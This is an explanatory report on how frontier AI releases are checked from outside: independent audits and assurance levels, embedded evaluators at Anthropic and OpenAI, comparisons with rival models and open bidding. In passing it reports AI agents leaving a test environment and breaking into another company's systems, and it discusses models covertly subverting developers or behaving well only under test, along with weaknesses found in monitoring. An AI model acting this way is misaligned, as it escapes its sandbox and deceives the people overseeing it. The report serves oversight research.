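# Outside checks on the release of frontier AI models: audits, comparisons with rival models and open bidding

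## Release decisions and what an outside check can add

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer, the company that builds the model, also decides when to release it to the public, often with a rival's launch or a promised date in mind. As of September 2026, no law required developers to let outsiders test a model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and acts on its own interpretation.

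An outside check is any test of a developer's decision to release a model that is made by someone other than the developer, or against something the developer does not control. Three kinds have serious advocates: audits by independent evaluators, comparisons with models that rivals have already released, and open bidding, in which any qualified party may offer to do the checking. Whether any of them can show that a release was sound depends on what the developer is deciding when it releases a model, and on what grounds.

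### How a model comes to be released

The process starts with evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers repeatedly test a model and fix the problems they find before deciding whether to release it.

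How a developer responds to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks require which precautions before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to harm on that scale, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

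Safeguards are meant to stop a released model from giving dangerous help. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, or offer the most capable version only to vetted customers. A jailbreak gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection, with sealed test environments during research, close monitoring while staff use the model internally, and defences against misuse once the public has access.

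Safeguards matter so much to release decisions because they let a developer release a model that it knows would be dangerous without them. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards to release its model Astra. *Path to Astra*, a company post of 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

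Company insiders make the final release decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These insiders may judge well, but an outsider who wants to know how well must either take the company's word or find other evidence.

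Outsiders mostly get the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. NPR found that details of how the developer reached those results can be scant. If outside organisations tested the model, the card may summarise their work. OpenAI supports fuller publication by the testers after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which set out its overall judgement of the danger from its models. These appear every three to six months rather than with each release, but the company promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

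Developers write their own frameworks and can rewrite them, so a company's statement that it followed its framework is a weaker assurance, even though there may be good reasons for each revision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to the industry-wide part on its own. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

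### Four claims behind a release

A developer that releases a model is asserting that the release is safe enough, whether or not it spells out why. The assertion usually rests on some mix of four claims:

1. The model's dangerous capabilities are below the threshold for concern.
2. The safeguards hold.
3. The risk that remains is acceptable.
4. No more testing was feasible in the time.

How much commercial pressure affects such claims at any one company is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model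 risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team ahead of a stock-market listing, though OpenAI denies having disbanded it. However, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The pause is the best evidence here because the company gave something up, while the rest consists of allegations, fears and promises. It is still possible to say how commercial pressure, if present, would affect each claim, and the effects would differ considerably between claims.

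The evidence that a model's dangerous capabilities are below the threshold is that testers tried to get it to do something dangerous and failed. Bringing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes better prompts, better tools, extra training and more computing time per problem. Testers in a hurry elicit less, so the model scores lower and looks safer. An early launch date therefore biases the evidence in the developer's favour even if nobody cheats. The need for revenue matters most in borderline cases, because a score above the threshold means expensive safeguards and perhaps a delay, and the company that would bear the expense also interprets the score.

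A rival's launch, by contrast, should not affect the assessment of what a model can do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written thresholds that reflect this. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses as its baseline what a team could do without the model, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a model's assessed danger does not fall when a competitor releases something similar.

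The safeguard claim depends even more on time. It is a prediction that attackers will not find a reliable jailbreak, based on friendly testers having found none, or only a few that the developer then fixed. How much that proves depends on how hard they searched, and a fixed launch date cuts the search short, while attackers have as long as they like afterwards. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to stay adequate but declines to guarantee it because attackers keep adapting. A developer short of revenue also has a reason to loosen its filter, since one strict enough to block every dangerous question about viruses will also block many virologists, who are paying customers and can leave if a rival's model answers them.

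When a developer claims that the remaining risk is acceptable, rivals' models become part of its official argument. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If someone else has released an equally dangerous model, the reasoning goes, one more adds little. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

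Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. When marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

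A company might hold back a model in March and release it in April because of something another company did, even though the model is just as dangerous. This could well be the right policy for the world as a whole, but it is not evidence that the model is safe, and an outside reviewer should assess the two separately. A company's need for revenue can also affect the decision if it is counted as a benefit. Anthropic's reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and Anthropic makes that judgment while earning money from the models.

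The claim that no more testing was feasible is the vaguest of the four, and developers seldom put it in writing. It depends on a release date that the developer usually picks, so it often means only that the developer preferred not to wait. A developer loses more by waiting when a rival has launched a model or cash is short, and missing an announced date is embarrassing. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with Astra before the model's release. That limit was not a technical one. To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know what the developer would have lost by waiting another month and what the testers would have done with the time.

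### Audits, rival comparisons and open bidding

An audit is a third party's verification of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. This definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which says that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own safety. An audit is broader than an evaluation. Anyone with an account can evaluate a public chatbot, but an auditor also needs internal records, unreleased versions of the model and conversations with staff, because part of the job is to find out whether the company did what it announced. The standard may be a law, industry practice or the developer's own framework. The choice is not always obvious. OpenAI, for example, has both its Preparedness Framework and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements such as those of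 the EU's AI Act, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

Evaluators are outside organisations that carry out evaluations or audits. Two of the better-known are METR and Apollo Research. Government bodies also test frontier models, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own with four research organisations in November. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's version gives much less than the employee-like access the company had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

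A rival comparison judges a model's risk against that of a reference model, an older model that is already available and that someone has judged acceptable. Comparisons are quick and cheap, and they directly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release would add to that from available models. They are only as reliable as the earlier judgement about the reference model.

Open bidding lets any qualified party compete to do the check. The developer or a government could put the work out to public tender, or offer a bounty to whoever finds a flaw. A legislature could also create a market of licensed verifiers, and the nonprofit Fathom has pushed for such laws. Because open bidding determines only who does the check, it can be combined with an audit or an evaluation of any depth.

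All three ideas appear in a single rule in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the rule in Appendix 3.5 of that chapter as a duty with two exceptions.

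The duty requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, to test the model for the large-scale risks the chapter covers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and if they reach their conclusions free of its control. They need expertise in the risk and secure ways of handling information, and the developer must give them adequate access, information and time.

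The developer may do without outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which in practice will often be one of the developer's own earlier models. It may also do without them if it could not appoint anyone qualified despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

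These routes give an outsider very different amounts of evidence. External testing produces new facts about the model. A comparison shows how the model differs from another one, and relies on existing evidence about that other model for the rest. A failed search for an evaluator provides no evidence about the model, because it shows only that no suitable evaluator was available on the terms offered. Samwald and colleagues clearly saw this, which is why the uncertainty has to count against the release. But the developer decides how much it counts, so a developer that doesn't want outside evaluators could benefit from an open call that gets no responses.

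A signatory must explain its release decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Act for these models. The report must include a justification if no external evaluator took part, and must describe whether and how any evaluators' input informed the decision. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full version may follow up to 15 business days later. The interim version must give the developer's reasons for going ahead, but it can leave out the evaluators' own reports and the justification for having had no evaluators, so the Office might not see that justification until three weeks after the launch.

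### When a pass means something

Suppose that one release in ten is unsafe, and that 80% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones fail an outside check. If a model passes, how likely is it to be unsafe?

The table compares this stricter check with a weaker one for 1,000 hypothetical releases, 100 of them unsafe. The weaker check has the same rate of false alarms, but only 15% of unsafe releases fail it.

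| | Stricter check | Weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases that fail (of 100) | 80 | 15 |
| Safe releases that fail (of 900) | 90 | 90 |
| Releases that pass | 830 | 895 |
| Unsafe releases among those that pass | 20 | 85 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 47% | 14% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a pass on the stricter check, the outsider's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83, or about 2.4%. A pass on the weaker check lowers it only to 9.5%, even though people did test the model and the developer can truthfully write in its system card that it passed an external assessment.

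An informative check is one that an unsafe release would probably fail, so its result should change an outsider's estimate of the risk. A check is nominal if safe and unsafe releases would pass it about equally often. Even honest, excellent evaluators may be able to run only a weak check if they have four days and a restricted version of the model. The same distinction applies to comparisons and bidding. If the reference model is itself unsafe, an equally unsafe new model will always pass the comparison, and almost any model will pass open bidding if the bounty is too small to attract skilled people.

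These figures are illustrative, and they depend as much on the starting estimate as on the check. If half of all releases were unsafe, a model that passed the stricter check would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous. For a model that can break into well-protected systems, even 2.4% might be too high. A pass is evidence about how likely harm is, but not about how much risk is tolerable. A developer that calls the remaining risk acceptable is making a claim about both.

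The second condition is that the result must be able to change the decision. If the stricter check fails 80 of 100 unsafe releases but developers go ahead regardless, all 100 still reach the public. A check that could not have affected the decision is also nominal, however good the testing was. Under the Code, a developer that finds the risks unacceptable must take measures such as holding the model back, restricting who can use it, adding safeguards or withdrawing it, and any of these would count as a change.

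Timing alone can prevent this condition from being met. Anthropic takes care to avoid conflicts of interest in the external review of its Risk Reports, and it lets reviewers publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of its going to those bodies, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Some outside experts usually give informal feedback earlier. Anthropic wants the full external review to come before the board's and may later require this. Until then, a damning review could still inform the public, lead Anthropic to tighten its safeguards or influence its next decision, but it would arrive too late to affect the executives' approval of the report under review.

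A check can also work even if no model fails it. A developer that expects a hard test may fix problems beforehand or hold the model back until it is ready, so that every model the evaluators see passes. Every model would also pass a check too weak to fail any. To distinguish an effective check from a weak one, outsiders need to know what would have happened to a bad model, and they can't learn that from a system card that records only the pass.

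## The view that deep independent audits can support a release

Advocates of audits want to send someone independent into the company to find out how hard its tests were and what it would have done if a model had failed them.

Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), make the fullest case for this view. They argue that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. For example, a full account of how a safeguard works can help people break it. Other details mean little to non-experts. Financial auditors handle the same difficulty by reading records that the public never sees and publishing a conclusion that the public can use.

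Supporters of independent audits distrust self-assessment even when developers act in good faith. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, while outsiders bring different assumptions and have no launch deadline to meet. Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. These findings suggest that the developers' own testing had missed some problems, though they don't prove that the released models were safe.

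On this view, an auditor should examine the whole company, not only the model it is about to release. An accurate test of one model can still give the wrong idea of the danger, because the company may be using a riskier version internally or may loosen a filter the week after the test. It may also guard its public product well but store the model where thieves can reach it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A check on the models OpenAI offered to the public would not have covered that exercise.

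The incident was one of two reasons that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for slowing the development of more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei considers this arrangement the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and points to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says such evaluators can check a company's practices down to the "nuts and bolts".

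Amodei has an interest here, since he also wants governments to hold Anthropic's rivals to the same standard. But Anthropic committed itself without waiting for them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

For release decisions, an audit is attractive because it can cover more than testing does. Testing alone reveals almost nothing about why the company thought the remaining risk acceptable, or whether it really had no time for more tests. The evidence on both questions is in meeting notes, decision logs and the memories of staff.

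### The steps of an audit

The first step is to agree on the claims to be checked. "Our model is safe" is too vague to audit. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which the companies announced in November 2026, covers four narrower claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor can look for evidence that would disprove each one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fix their criteria before they see any results, so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. They also want auditors to be free to widen their enquiries if they find something unexpected.

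The auditor then needs access. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works and how the company trained it, while white-box access lets them examine the whole model. The auditor may also need internal risk assessments, incident reports and interviews. Companies can protect their secrets by having auditors work on site or on monitored laptops. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could withhold the worst evidence without hurting its audit result.

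Next, the auditor should test the model and its safeguards separately. Testers can turn the filters off to find out what the model can do, and turn them on to see what gets through when they attack as a determined criminal would. They can also repeat some of the developer's own tests to see whether it reported only the flattering results, and confirm that the version they tested is the one customers will get. The developer should not keep the test questions or train on them.

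Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well for evaluators and differently after release. An auditor who sees only the model's answers might be unable to detect this, even with good questions. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

The auditor also examines how the developer reached its decision by reading release checklists and records of disputes that staff took to their superiors, then asking people in different departments whether the company really works as these documents describe. The auditor checks the developer's argument too. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence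 about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. The conclusion could still be true, but an outsider who had relied on the survey had reason to be less confident in it.

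The auditor's report should then describe the scope of the work, anything left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence they deserve. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the board and executives, and a redacted version or summary to the public.

Finally, the developer responds. It can correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing evidence, or fix a problem before the report comes out. The auditor should document any comments from the developer so that readers can see what it disputed. In an early example of a public response, METR reviewed the safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up.

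### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can follow all these steps and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards or paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit; anything the company hides |
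| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training data and logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
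| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is useful, but it covers only one system and depends on the company having described that system honestly. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its own release rules. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can say much about the release decision.

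At AAL-3, the auditor could use records of how the company used its computing power to confirm that it had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 draws on arms-control treaty verification. It should hold up even if a well-funded company tries to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

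The level of audit an outsider needs depends on what they fear. Someone who thinks developers are honest but hurried could learn a lot from AAL-2, because hurry leads to skipped tests and careless records. But a clean AAL-2 report should carry little weight with someone who thinks a developer would lie to protect a launch, since a competent liar could pass. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

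They loosely estimate that costs rise with the level of assurance: an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. According to METR (2025), the public version of Anthropic's report already contained much of the evidence for the company's claims, including test results and observations of models in use. The reviewers were therefore assessing a case that Anthropic had built.

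For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, given enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were very uncertain about both dates.

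An AAL-2 audit takes months, but developers release models faster than that. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release would trigger a shorter review, automated monitoring would track daily changes, and a certificate would lapse if the model or its safeguards changed significantly. An evaluator who already works inside the company is well placed to do this, because they don't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems afresh for each release.

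### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how to make embedded evaluation credible. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
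2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to report disagreements.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, with only narrow, time-limited redactions.
4. The company cannot retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and their funding would survive such findings.
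5. Their access matches that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the fifth condition. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

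METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has similar publication rights but much deeper access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with Hugging Face in October.

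By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's position looks like AAL-2 with unusually good access to staff. AAL-3 would require several auditors, a full view of every model and authority to examine anything, including the architecture that Anthropic withholds.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November are narrower. The company describes them as a first phase, which also supports its commitments under a White House accord. Each of its four evaluators has a different task:

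- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months on the four claims about subversion. They can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It chooses what to investigate within that run. A second assessment, of the systems that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, still awaited agreement on its scope.
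- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training are good enough and cover enough ground.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but ITPro notes that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo therefore has less access to people than a demanding AAL-2 audit would need, though its technical access goes beyond AAL-1. Apollo called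 the pilot an ambitious first step.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap because that check was the first task on Amodei's list. The initial assessments concentrate on training and internal use. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further study of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. Until then, the four agreements may provide rather little evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release its models, even if they reveal a good deal about the models themselves.

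### What a small team can establish

Even with full access, a small team may be unable to examine everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades, while METR's six must keep up with a large volume of internal documents and design their own tests. From his experience of security audits, Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach and leave other areas unexamined. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot until the number of evaluators grows with the capability of the models.

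How damaging this is depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose a company has 5,000 safety records and staff broke the rules in 100 of them. An evaluator who reads 150 records chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one record contains the evidence, the chance is 3%. Six people can detect widespread carelessness without reading everything, but they could easily miss one concealed decision. The calculation assumes the evaluators choose the sample. If the company chooses, as OpenAI does with Apollo's interviews, the evaluators might find nothing even when violations are common.

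Small teams have found real flaws when they had a narrow target. In work METR published in March 2026, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. These exercises are good evidence that monitoring at both companies had weaknesses, though finding none in so short a search would have been only weak evidence that none existed.

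Access is easy to announce, but however many people have it, it yields evidence only when an evaluator uses it to carry out an informative check. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful now that major developers have promised to let evaluators in. METR's criticism of the Anthropic survey illustrates the problem. The reviewers could see the results, but the results provided little information about the risk.

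Advocates of audits can accept all of this. Access lets auditors run better tests, and assurance levels exist partly to stop readers from assuming that they did. An outsider can judge how much to trust a clean result if the report states what the evaluators looked for, what they could not see and how likely they were to notice a problem, but not if it states only that they had employee-level access.

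The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives outside assessment a smaller role, as a complement to internal work where appropriate. There is a reasonable case for this, since developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, and each outsider with deep access is another possible source of leaks. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to complement internal safety work, and the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories regard embedded evaluation as only one part of outside oversight. The disagreement is over "where appropriate", if that leaves the decision to the developer. A company that is behind schedule, or worried about what an auditor might find, would have the strongest reasons to call an audit inappropriate. Brundage and colleagues propose at least an AAL-1 audit for every frontier developer, which would remove part of that discretion but leave open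 which developers need a deeper audit.

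## The view that comparison with rival models is enough

An audit can take months, but comparing a new model with one already on the market can take days, since the benchmarks exist and the other model is usually easy to access. Supporters of rival comparison also think it is more relevant, because the public mainly needs to know how much more dangerous the release will make the world.

Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's computers, and a model willing to help is free to download. If a second company now releases an equally capable model, the attacker can do little that they couldn't do already. Holding the second model back would deprive honest users of a useful tool and barely protect the hospital. It would therefore be enough for an outsider to show that the new model is no more capable than the existing one and no easier to misuse, without the very hard task of establishing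 that it is safe in an absolute sense.

The EU's Code of Practice applies this argument from marginal risk almost without qualification in its rules on model theft. It requires developers to protect their models from theft, but exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, are publicly available for download. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, and nobody can recall the stronger one once people have copied it. The main difficulty is deciding what "less capable" means, since a model could be weaker overall but better at biology.

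An existing model also has a track record. Millions of people may have used it for a year, including some who tried hard to abuse it, and no laboratory test can match that. If a new model is similar enough, some of this reassurance should apply to it too, but less so for rarer harms. Common problems would have shown up within a year, but a model with a 20% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe has an 80% chance of getting through its first year without one. A year without a catastrophe is therefore rather weak evidence about the harms that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

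OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all given rivals' models some role in their safety frameworks, though the details differ a good deal. None of the four treats comparison as sufficient for every release.

### What a rival's release can change

OpenAI's clause, the best known, lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

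Fortune reported that critics of the 2025 framework objected to this clause in particular. Under the clause, a competitor's recklessness doesn't by itself entitle OpenAI to release anything. But the duty to stay more protective than the rival requires less of OpenAI when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If the rival has none, a simple filter would be enough. Only the condition on overall risk would then meaningfully limit a release, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

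Another passage in the same framework may matter more from day to day. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which covers rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the public evidence about how well their makers protect them. The passage does not repeat the conditions about announcing a change or staying ahead of the rival. OpenAI could apparently give weight to a rival's model in an ordinary decision without formally lowering any requirement, and so without telling anyone.

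Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives comparison a more routine role. Google may still release a model that could seriously help with misuse, such as building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, if the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers the strength of its safeguards, the scope of the release, past incidents, and what other public models can do. If those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", it regards the marginal risk of its own release as probably low. The passage doesn't require Google to stay ahead of the rival or to announce that the comparison affected its decision.

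Google applies similar reasoning to model theft. It can count its security as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. For models that could automate AI research, Google does not list rivals' models among the considerations for release, but it can still judge its security against that of other developers. Google justifies these comparisons by arguing that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them.

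Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from a model that runs only on a rival's servers may be avoidable, because the rival can withdraw or repair it. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of this argument, its Risk Report must explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

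Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to existing risk. This especially helps outsiders, who might otherwise mistake "no worse than the others" for "safe".

Comparison with rivals can raise precautions as well as lower them. If every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own models until it does. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

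Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses rivals' models mainly for planning. Early in development, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models from its own work and other companies'. It uses them to anticipate risks, choose tests and identify safeguards that might be suitable, and it publishes the reference models' results beside those of the new model. Meta bases its release decision on how much it thinks the new model, with its safeguards in place, would contribute to a catastrophe.

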